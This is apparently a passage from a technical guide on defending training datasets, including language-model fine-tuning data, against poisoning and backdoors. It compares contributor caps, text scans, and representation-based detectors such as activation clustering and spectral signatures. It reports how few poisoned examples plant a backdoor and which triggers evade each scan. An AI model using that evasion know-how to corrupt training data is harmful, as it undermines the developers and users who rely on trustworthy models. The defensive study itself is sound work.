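A compromised model can poison the training data even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose the team uses a model with a blind spot for password theft to label 5,000 alerts, including the payroll one. The record of origin correctly names the model, and a hash confirms that nobody has altered its weights since the download, but the payroll alert is still mislabelled. A reviewer could catch that error, but other poison would be harder to spot, such as the ordinary answers that Draganov and colleagues used to pass on a hidden preference. The record should therefore include the model version,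 its instructions and any outside text in its input, so that the team can later find everything produced in the same way.

### Limits on each contributor

Capping the number of examples the team accepts from each contributor limits the damage dishonest contributors can do, even if the team doesn't know who they are. With a cap of *k* examples, *m* dishonest contributors can add at most *mk*. Three of them could add at most 150 examples under a cap of 50, while a single one could add thousands if there were no cap.

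However, 150 poisoned examples may be more than enough, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. A cap of 5 examples per contributor would reduce the maximum from 150 to 15, but a dataset of 10,000 examples would then need at least 2,000 contributors instead of 200. A company with ten analysts would have to let each supply 1,000 examples, so one dishonest analyst could add more than enough poison. Such a company might do better with a low cap on the riskiest labels, such as "benign" for an alert that the existing detector flags as an attack. Anyone who exceeds that cap would need a second reviewer for each further label of this kind.

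The cap has to cover changed labels and deletions as well as new examples. Otherwise, an insider could relabel other people's alerts, or delete the correctly labelled attacks that would counteract the poison. The cap also has to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone with 40 accounts and a cap of 50 on each could add 2,000 examples. OWASP gives the example of attackers who post positive reviews from fake accounts to influence a product recommendation system. Logs have a similar weakness, since one intruder can generate events from several machines.

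For data collected from the web, the NSA sheet suggests requiring agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so an attacker would have to alter many sites. Similarly, the security team could require two independent labels for each alert.

Other defences depend on these controls. A scan of the training data won't catch examples that an attacker adds after it has finished. For the same reason, OWASP recommends using a separate, trusted training environment when adding noise to the data to disrupt triggers. If a scan compares new data with a trusted reference set, that set and the scan's settings also need protection. Voting can tolerate only a limited number of corrupted examples or subsets, and a cap on contributions helps keep an attacker within that limit. If each contributor's examples go to only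 one of the voting models, three corrupted contributors can affect at most three models.

### Official advice and EU law

The NSA sheet is not legally binding. Its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (CISA, 2025), encourages US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. NIST recommends access controls, data checks and verifiable records of origin against targeted poisoning, which it considers notoriously hard to defend against. For web data, NIST describes a hash check in which the provider publishes the hashes and the downloader verifies the data against them.

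Some of the advice is weaker. The NSA sheet and OWASP suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues give little support to this when the clean data is unrelated to the trigger. The NSA sheet also treats abrupt changes in performance as a more likely sign of attack than gradual ones, but a blind spot for one server may produce no visible change of either kind.

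The EU's AI Act will require protection against poisoning for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. It doesn't prescribe a particular method, such as hashes or signatures. The article's general requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties", which describes an outside intruder better than an employee with valid access. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't have this restriction, so it arguably covers insiders too.

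The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the previous date as 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety rules, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A model that only sorts a company's own security alerts may not count as high-risk.

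### Incidents and missing measurements

NIST describes three real poisoning cases, all through channels open to outsiders. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted slightly different copies of a ransomware program through a virus-sharing platform, causing the malware service VirusTotal to misclassify that type of ransomware.

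All three systems kept learning from new submissions, so the attackers didn't need to break into a dataset. Hashes and signatures wouldn't have caught the poisoned data, because they detect changes made after submission. Reviewing submissions before each update might have helped. Limiting how much each user could submit might also have helped, unless the attackers had enough accounts to get around the limit.

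These cases don't test how well strict permissions work against an intruder or an insider. The NSA guidance sheet gives prices for attacks but no figures for how much its controls reduce them, and NIST and OWASP recommend access control and records of origin without measuring their effect. A company could measure its own controls by asking a trusted tester to try to add harmless, secretly marked examples to the data, then counting how many reach the frozen version.

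## Scanning the text of training examples

Access controls can't stop someone who has permission to add labels from adding a false one, so the team also needs to examine the examples. The simplest scans look only at the text. Some check a yes-or-no property, such as whether an example contains a known malicious phrase. Others give each example a score, and the team flags every example beyond a chosen threshold.

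### Known strings

A signature scan compares each example with a list of patterns already known to be malicious, such as a trigger phrase from a published attack, a phishing address or the hash of a poisoned file. The scan needs no threshold, because an example either matches or doesn't. False positives are rare if the patterns are long and specific. A signature scan is the right tool when, for example, a supplier admits that 300 particular records in an old delivery were poisoned.

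The list contains only patterns that someone has already found and reported, so a newly invented phrase gets through. Hash matching is even easier to evade, since changing one character changes the hash. Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs collecting AI training data, generates a new response to every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that content fingerprints can't trace this kind of poison.

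Some triggers are too common in legitimate text to be useful on a list of signatures. A signature for "Alice" would flag every alert about her, almost all of them legitimate. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used the topic of AI as a trigger, so that any question about it set off the planted behaviour. They also had three language models paraphrase the poisoned examples, which doesn't require knowing what the trigger is. Paraphrasing removed every rare-word trigger and over 99% of the invisible-character triggers. But over 99% of the examples with the topic trigger were still about AI, and a model fine-tuned on them still learned the backdoor.

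### Near-duplicates

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples may produce them by copying one example with small changes. To find such copies, a scan cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two texts A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Checking every pair in a set of 100,000 texts would take about 5 billion comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals J, so the share of matches across 100 different hash functions is a good estimate of J. The team keeps one text from each group whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, and can adjust the threshold after looking at pairs just above and below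 it.

How well scanning for duplicates works depends on how the attacker writes the poison. Zhang and colleagues looked at archived output from websites that trap web crawlers in endless generated pages. One homemade trap reused its pages, so 179 archived copies contained only 55 distinct documents. A trap called Nepenthes had 495 distinct documents in 511 copies, so removing duplicates would hardly have reduced its output.

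The scan can also delete genuine security alerts, because monitoring software generates them from templates and two alerts may differ only in the time and the user name. A threshold of 0.8 could delete most of the dataset.

### Word frequencies

A trigger has to appear in many poisoned examples, which may make it more common than it should be. The team can look for such words by comparing the new data with a trusted dataset. If a word *w* occurs in *c*(*w*) of the *n* new examples and in *c*₀(*w*) of the *n*₀ trusted ones, the frequency ratio is

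R(*w*) = [(*c*(*w*) + 1) / *n*] / [(*c*₀(*w*) + 1) / *n*₀].

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. Suppose both datasets have 100,000 examples. A nonsense word that occurs in 250 new examples and no trusted ones has a ratio of 251. If "Alice" occurs in 350 new examples and 100 trusted ones, its ratio is about 3.5.

To set a threshold, the team can split the trusted data in half, compare the halves with each other and choose a ratio that few words exceed. This underestimates the false positives, because new data also differs from old data for harmless reasons. For example, the name of a newly installed program could have a ratio as high as the nonsense word's. If the data contains 50,000 different words, a threshold that only 1% of harmless words exceed still leaves about 500 words for someone to check.

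Counting words separately for each label narrows the search. If a strange word appears in 250 alerts labelled "benign" and in none labelled "attack", it is worth checking. *WeDef* (2022) describes a similar, older method called BFClass. A language model picks out suspicious words, and BFClass keeps those strongly associated with one label. It then deletes each remaining word from the examples that contain it and checks whether the poisoned model's predictions change.

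Frequency scans suit triggers that are rare elsewhere. They are much weaker against a topic, which an attacker can express in many different words.

### Perplexity

A team can also scan training data by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a text *x* has L tokens and the model gives each token a probability *p* based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/L) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ),

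where the sum runs over all the tokens. The team runs each example through a model, often a small and cheap one, and flags those with unusually high perplexity. This suits garbled text and nonsense triggers.

But a single strange word may have little effect on the perplexity of a long example. If the model gives each of three tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering one of these probabilities to 0.01 raises it to 7.4. In a text of 100 tokens, the same change raises it only to 2.1.

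ONION, a defence from 2021, dealt with this by deleting one word at a time and measuring how far the perplexity fell. If *p*₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and *pᵢ* is the perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is *p*₀ − *pᵢ*. ONION removed words that scored above a threshold. This works against a nonsense word in an otherwise normal sentence, but not against a trigger that fits its sentence. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed far more of the paper's poisoned examples than it caught, because they kept a normal sentence structure.

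*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits a text in two and compares the perplexity of the parts, on the assumption that perplexity varies more within poisoned text than within ordinary text. The paper applies this method to documents that a model looks up when answering, but a team could also use it on training examples.

To set the threshold, the team needs examples it trusts. *Cordyceps* (2026), a study of data poisoning, used a version of ONION to score 500 clean examples from outside the training data, then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that 5% of clean examples would exceed it. Only 25 of the 500 lie above that point, so the real false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, even if the new data is just like the sample.

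Wu and colleagues tested a perplexity scan on three poisoned fine-tuning datasets. They scored the inputs with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and compared the poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. They allowed a false positive rate of at most 5%.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 5% | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
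| Tweets | 10% | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | 2% | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

The scan did worse on every dataset than flagging 5% of the examples at random, which would have caught about 5% of the poison. The poison was easier to predict than the clean text. In the tweets, a poisoned example had lower perplexity than a clean one in about 90% of pairs.

Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging low perplexity instead might help. It might, but the perplexity gap in the tweets could come from their subject. The trigger was any mention of AI, and tweets about AI may be more predictable than others, in which case the scan would also flag innocent ones.

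*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a low-perplexity scan on news articles that a forecasting model looked up, rather than on training data. The fake articles, written by a language model, had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for real news, and the scan removed all of them at a 5% false positive rate. A small change in how the language model generated the articles raised their median to 5.8, and the scan then caught only 31%. The changed articles misled the forecaster just as effectively.

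A low-perplexity scan would suit the alert team badly because legitimate text written from a template is also easy to predict. A high-perplexity scan could flag the correctly labelled attacks that the detector most needs to learn from, because real attacks often involve odd commands and file names.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a model trained on texts rated by people or other models to score how good a text is. Simpler filters use fixed rules, such as requiring most words to contain a letter. The developer usually sets the threshold according to how much data to keep. Like high-perplexity scans, these filters are suited to catching badly written poison.

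Simple filters could probably have removed the poison used in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted secret responses in models during pre-training so that the owner of a dataset could later prove that someone had used it. Their poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words and word fragments, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

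Bouaziz and colleagues think a perplexity filter would work as well, but their evidence for that is weaker. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but give no figure for clean text. A perplexity of 8.6 isn't unusual on its own, since the real news articles in *The Corroboration Illusion* had a median of 8.9, though under a different model. Bouaziz and colleagues also don't report how much clean text either filter would remove.

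Scans can miss poison that is well written but wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of Poison Fountain's outputs by hand and found errors, such as invented facts and faulty logic, in 68% of them. They then ran the service's output through filters that developers use to prepare pre-training data. The code filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. One quality classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages, perhaps because most of Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation.

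The filters did remove some of the text, but because of its format. The rule that words must contain letters caused most of these removals, and it removed real technical documentation even more often.

Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks, on a film-review classifier, a code-writing model and a chatbot's safety training. The share of poisoned texts that passed the filters was within 6.4 percentage points of the share for clean versions of the same texts. These filters were built for pre-training, so a team could design stricter ones for a narrow fine-tuning task.

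### Review by a language model

A language model can also review an example against written criteria and return a verdict, or a score that the team compares with a threshold. Unlike the other scans, it can assess meaning. For instance, it might flag an answer that helps with a harmful request, as the poisoned answers in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments did.

The success of a text scan depends on whether its criteria cover what the attacker did. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples make a model reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. Each one looks harmless, such as a request for a question about matrices, answered with one. Furukawa and Oprea asked a language model to judge every example on five criteria, including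 relevance to the task, safety and privacy.

The judge caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples. It flagged about 235 examples, of which about 4 (1.7%) were poisoned. Almost 2% of the dataset was poisoned, so picking examples at random would have done about as well. The best of the other detectors tested, which works on numerical representations of the text, caught 39% of the poisoned examples.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with hidden advertising. Its poisoned answers did the requested task but also promoted a fictitious company. With 25 of these among 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the model advertised the company in 69% of its answers on the targeted task. A reviewing model scored each example for bias from 1 to 10 and gave the poisoned examples the same low range of scores as clean ones. The poisoned answers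 had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean answers, so a scan for high perplexity would also have missed them.

This was a hard test for the reviewer, because the attacker had already revised the answers until another language model gave them low bias scores. The reviewer and that model both came from the Qwen family and may have similar weaknesses. An attacker without such a model to test against might evade the reviewer less often.

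The paper proposes writing specific rules for each task and sending violations to a person. A rule for product reviews might forbid recommending other products, and a rule for code might allow only approved software libraries. People can write these rules without knowing what the attacker wants, but they need to know what a normal answer looks like, which is easier for a narrow task than for a general chatbot.

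The most obvious way for the alert team to use a reviewer is to have it label each alert again without showing it the existing label, then flag disagreements. This could catch Alice's attacks labelled "benign", which the other text scans would probably miss because the alerts themselves look normal. It fails if the reviewer also labels those attacks "benign", and the reviewer may not be good enough. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

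### Fluent text with correct labels

Text scans catch crude poison. In control tests by Draganov and colleagues, they found every example with a planted nonsense word. But most scans score each example separately, so if a poisoned example has a correct label and reads like its neighbours, no threshold can separate it from them.

The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) altered 10 of the 1,000 worked solutions used to fine-tune a 14-billion-weight model, changing only the reasoning between the question and the final answer. The fine-tuned model recommended a fictitious textbook in 79% of its answers to questions about organic chemistry study materials. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned solutions also flagged 18% of the clean ones.

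Clean-label poison in the alert dataset, such as harmless alerts that all share an unusual program name, presents the same problem. Even a perfect reviewer would approve each alert individually, because the only clue is that the name keeps appearing with the same label. A frequency scan could detect that, but a popular new program would produce the same pattern. Someone would have to find out what the program is and why it suddenly appears in so many alerts.

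### Finding 250 poisoned examples among 100,000

Even a scan that catches every poisoned example can create a lot of extra work, because most of the examples it flags may be clean. If 250 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, a scan that catches all of them with a 5% false positive rate also flags about 4,990 of the 99,750 clean examples. Only about 4.8% of the roughly 5,240 flagged examples are poisoned.

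The scan seems accurate, but clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 399 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the clean ones produces many false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the scan would flag about 350 examples, 71% of them poisoned. With the 2.8% detection rate that Wu and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions, it would flag nearly 5,000 examples and find 7 of the 250 poisoned ones.

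The team could delete everything the scan flags. This takes no staff time and removes all the poison if the scan catches all of it. It also removes 5% of the clean data, which may not matter if the remaining data is similar. But the scan selects unusual examples, and these may include most of the team's records of a rare kind of attack. If so, deleting them could cause the model to miss that kind of attack, even if nobody had poisoned the data. Deletion would also remove correctly labelled attacks that might have counteracted any poison the scan missed.

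Human review keeps the good examples but takes time. At two minutes each, 5,240 alerts take about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks for one analyst. Only one alert in 21 is poisoned, so the analyst can easily start approving alerts out of habit. If she misses a tenth of the poison, 25 poisoned examples stay in the dataset. The rough formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives a backdoor success rate of about two-thirds for 25 poisoned examples. Review also does little against poison with correct labels, because the analyst has no error to find.

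A second scan can shorten the queue. If it also catches all the poison and flags 5% of the clean examples independently of the first, only about 250 clean examples are flagged by both scans, and half of the remaining 500 or so examples are poisoned. Real scans overlap more, because both are likely to flag a strange but genuine alert.

The team can also handle flagged examples differently depending on how much harm an error would do. It could delete those that show routine activity, which are easy to replace, and have analysts check the ones that resemble attacks. Grouping the flagged examples by contributor would also help. If one contractor supplied 2% of the data but 10% of the flagged examples, her labels are a sensible place to start checking.

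## Statistical anomaly scans of representations and training behaviour

A poisoned example can read like ordinary text and still stand out inside a model trained on it. To look for poisoned examples, the team fine-tunes a model on the untrusted data and examines how that model encodes each example, or how each example affected training. The team then removes the suspicious examples and trains a new model on the rest, using the first model only for the scan.

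### Why poison can form a group of its own

The model gives a clean and a poisoned example the same answer for different reasons, and the reasons should show up in its representations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) bases its scan on this difference. For example, Alice's attacks are labelled "benign" but, unlike the clean benign alerts, contain signs of an attack. To answer "benign" to both, the model needs an internal signal that outweighs those signs, and Alice's name can provide it.

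Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that training should amplify the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone predicts the label well. Poisoned inputs that are hard to tell from clean ones at the start may therefore be far from them by the last layers.

Both teams found evidence of this in image classifiers. Chen and colleagues poisoned a tenth of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to sort clean from poisoned images automatically. Sorting was 58.6% accurate using raw pixels and 99.97% accurate using the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues also couldn't find their poison in raw images. Comparing the lengths of the representation vectors wasn't enough either, because the clean and poisoned lengths overlapped.

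In a language model, the team would usually take the last token's representation from one of the last layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is a list of 4,096 numbers per example.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, called activation clustering, has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer.
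3. Group the examples by label and treat each label separately.
4. Reduce each representation to about ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
5. Split each class in two with *k*-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
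6. Inspect the smaller group.

The last step matters because *k*-means always returns two groups, even if the class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging the groups. Comparing their sizes needs the least computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, so a group with only 10% of the class is suspicious if an attacker could plausibly have poisoned that much.

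Another check, the silhouette score, measures how distinct the two groups are. For each example, let *a* be its average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) over all examples. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

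The most reliable check was to do an extra training run without the suspicious group and use the resulting model to classify that group. A model that has never seen Alice's mislabelled attacks should classify them as attacks. The check divides the number of examples that the model gives their original label by the number that it gives the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

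Chen and colleagues also tested film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that these made up a tenth of the negative class. The scan perfectly separated the clean and poisoned reviews into two groups, one of 4,798 reviews and one of 479. Typical words in the smaller group included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews, so an analyst could recognise the attack from the list.

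A tenth of a class is a large share, though, and *k*-means has more trouble isolating a smaller one. It looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances to the centres. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples in half reduces them by about 0.64σ² per example, where σ is the standard deviation in the cloud's widest direction. Splitting off a poisoned share ε whose centre lies at distance *D* from the clean centre reduces them by ε(1 − ε)*D*². At 10% poison, separating the poison is the better split once *D* exceeds 2.7σ. At 0.25%, *D* must exceed 16σ; otherwise the algorithm cuts the clean data in half and leaves the poison inside one of the halves. ICA usually rescales the data, which helps if the poison's direction is among the ten it keeps.

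Natural groups within a class could also interfere with the scan, since the "benign" class contains backups, logins and software updates. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the scan still found nearly all the poison. They suggest that training didn't require the model to distinguish between digits with the same label. A language model can already distinguish backups from logins before fine-tuning, so its natural groups may be further apart.

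### Spectral signatures

The spectral method of Tran and colleagues scores examples individually instead of splitting the class. For each label, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation and subtract it from every example's representation. This is called centring.
2. Find the direction *v* along which the centred representations vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
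3. Give each example *x* the score τ(*x*) = ((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*)², where R(*x*) is its representation and R̄ is the average. This is its squared position along *v*.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number the attacker is thought to have poisoned.

The team then trains a new model on what remains.

Suppose the "benign" class has ten examples, each represented by two numbers. Eight are clean, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two poisoned ones are both at (3, 4). The average is (0.6, 0.8). The variance of the first number is 1.84, that of the second is 2.96, and their covariance is 1.92. The direction of greatest variance is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which points from the clean examples towards the poison. The variance is 4.4 along *v* and only 0.4 at right angles to it.

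| Example | Representation | Position along *v* after centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Poisoned | (3, 4) | +4.0 | 16.00 |

If the team allows for two poisoned examples, it removes the top three. It loses both poisoned examples and one clean one.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To one class, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel. The scan removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the share of marked test images misclassified as the attacker intended from 74.2% to 2.0%. The share was 1.2% for a model trained on clean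 data.

The scan removes examples from all ten classes because it does not identify which one the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 examples per class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The team therefore loses 7% of its clean data, and would lose about as much if none of the data were poisoned.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, below one half. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

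‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance has less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones within it. For 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, this would mean flagging at most about 250 clean ones.

The poisoned share appears in the condition because it determines how much the poison adds to the variance. With Δ = μ₁ − μ₂, the covariance of the whole class is

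Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances within the two groups. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between the groups. If the clean examples hardly vary along that line, it becomes the direction of greatest variance only when this added amount exceeds roughly σ², the variance in the clean data's widest direction.

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance at which the poison adds σ² | Distance that guarantees separation |
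|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3σ | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 4.6σ | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 10.1σ | 24.5σ |
| 0.25% | 20.0σ | 49.0σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the scan can succeed at smaller distances. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their proof covers data of almost any shape. For bell-shaped data, a distance of about 6σ would separate poison that makes up 0.25% of the data if the team already knew the right direction. Finding that direction is the hard part, because even at 10σ, where the two groups would barely overlap along the line between them, the scan could pick another direction and miss every poisoned example.

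In Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment, about 90 of Alice's attacks were mixed with about 765 clean benign alerts, making up 10.5% of the total. A spectral scan would have had a fair chance of finding them. The same 90 examples would be far harder to find among 100,000, although experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that they might do nearly as much damage.

For a finite dataset, Tran and colleagues raise the constant from 6 to 10 and require at least on the order of (*d* log *n*)/ε examples, where *d* is the length of the representation and *n* the number of examples. With *d* at 4,096 and ε at 0.25%, *d*/ε alone is 1.6 million. A company with 100,000 alerts would have to shorten the representations first, which could discard the direction that reveals the poison.

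### SPECTRE and the choice of scale

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) is designed to detect poison that lies in a direction where clean data vary little. It rescales the data before searching for unusual variance.

Suppose the eight clean examples are now at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and the two poisoned ones are at (0, 5). The poisoned examples are as far from the clean average as before. But the variance is 40 in the first number and 4.4 in the second, so the spectral method uses only the first to score examples. The four clean examples at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) score 100 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the scan removes three of those clean examples.

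The clean examples alone have variances of 50 and 0.5. Dividing each number by the corresponding standard deviation, 7.07 or 0.71, gives the clean data equal variance in both directions. The whole class now has variances of 0.8 and 8.8, so the scan scores examples along the second number. The poisoned examples score 32, and no clean example scores above 8.

The team doesn't know which examples are clean, and the variance of all ten would be useless for this purpose, because dividing by it makes both directions equally wide with the poison included. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which limits the effect of a small number of extreme examples. In outline, it first reduces the representations to fewer directions and estimates the clean average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ robustly. It then replaces each representation by

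*z* = Σ̂^(−1/2) (R(*x*) − μ̂),

scores the examples by how far they lie along the directions that still have unusual variance, and removes the highest.

Rare poison is still hard to detect after rescaling. If it makes up 0.25% of the examples and lies at a distance of 6σ, it raises the variance along its direction by only 9%. With 100,000 examples of 4,096 numbers each, chance alone produces a direction with about 45% extra variance. With 50 numbers each, chance produces only about 5%, so the poison becomes detectable, but SPECTRE has to choose those 50 directions before the poison's location is known.

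Rescaling also magnifies small genuine groups. Alerts from a newly installed program could stand out just as clearly as the poison.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, a general method for finding outliers that dates from 2008, needs neither averages nor covariances. It takes a small random sample, often 256 examples, and picks one of the numbers in the representation at random. It then cuts the sample at a random value of that number and keeps cutting the pieces in the same way until each example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after few cuts. The method builds many such trees and scores each example by

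*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of cuts for that example and *c* is the number expected for a typical one. With samples of 256, *c* is about 10.2. An example that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

The rarity of poisoned examples is less of a problem for an isolation forest than for clustering. If 250 of 100,000 alerts are poisoned, a tree's sample of 256 contains 0.64 poisoned examples on average. A poisoned example therefore rarely shares a tree with many similar ones, which would take extra cuts to separate.

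The length of the representation is a bigger problem. If the trigger affects 10 of 4,096 numbers, only about one cut in 400 uses any of them, and most trees never use them at all. Shortening the representations helps, but it carries the same risk of losing the direction that distinguishes the poisoned examples.

### Weaker results on other kinds of poison

The early successes of anomaly scans were mostly against mislabelled examples that shared a fixed trigger and made up a tenth of a class, or not much less. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon reported a counterexample.

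The poisoned images carry no visible trigger and no false labels. The test gave the spectral method an advantage by specifying which class was poisoned, and 100 of that class's 800 images were. The scan flagged 135 images per test. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. A 12.5% poisoning rate is high enough for a spectral scan, but the clean and poisoned representations were barely separated, so the scan had little difference to detect.

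The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, can also defeat methods that cluster representations. Tran and colleagues removed most of their poison in a similar setting, so the result depends on the details of the attack and the scan.

Researchers still use the spectral method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where a 1% poisoning rate was enough for a 100% attack success rate. But the method needs labels to divide the data into classes, and much fine-tuning data has none because the desired output is free text. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied poison that works without a trigger in models that summarise documents. They report that activation clustering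 and two detectors designed to find triggers caught less than 4% of it.

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea compared three newer text anomaly detectors on their poisoned mathematics dataset. CVDD learns a description of normal text and measures how far each example departs from it. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about words and whole sequences. SIK, the Simplified Isolation Kernel, converts representations into sparse features. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% after removing duplicates.

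Five of the nine combinations found no poison. CVDD did best when run on responses alone, with 37% of the examples it flagged being poisoned. That fell to 14% when the questions were included. The poisoned responses themselves contain questions, which are unusual in a dataset of worked solutions, and the added text may have hidden this clue. DATE found 40% of the poisoned requests, but judging by the figures, only about five distinct ones remained after duplicates were removed, so it probably found two.

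The 2% cut-off gave these detectors an advantage that a real team wouldn't have, because it matched the true share of poison. But they looked for unusual text without using the representations of a model fine-tuned on the poison, so the comparison doesn't directly test activation clustering or spectral signatures.

A more successful recent method works on pairs of images and text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another, which should leave repeated patterns in the data. Their scan checks, for instance, whether similar images have similar captions, and whether deleting a repeated phrase makes a caption fit its image better. It ranks all examples by several such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings. It does not require estimating how much of the data is poisoned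 or training a model on the suspect data.

Across 19 set-ups, the scan removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attacks designed to evade it and removed data unnecessarily from clean collections. Most of its measures compare an image with its caption, so a team with only text couldn't use it unchanged. If 0.25% of the examples are poisoned, a 5.4% false positive rate also means that the scan flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones, as text scans do.

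### Filters based on loss

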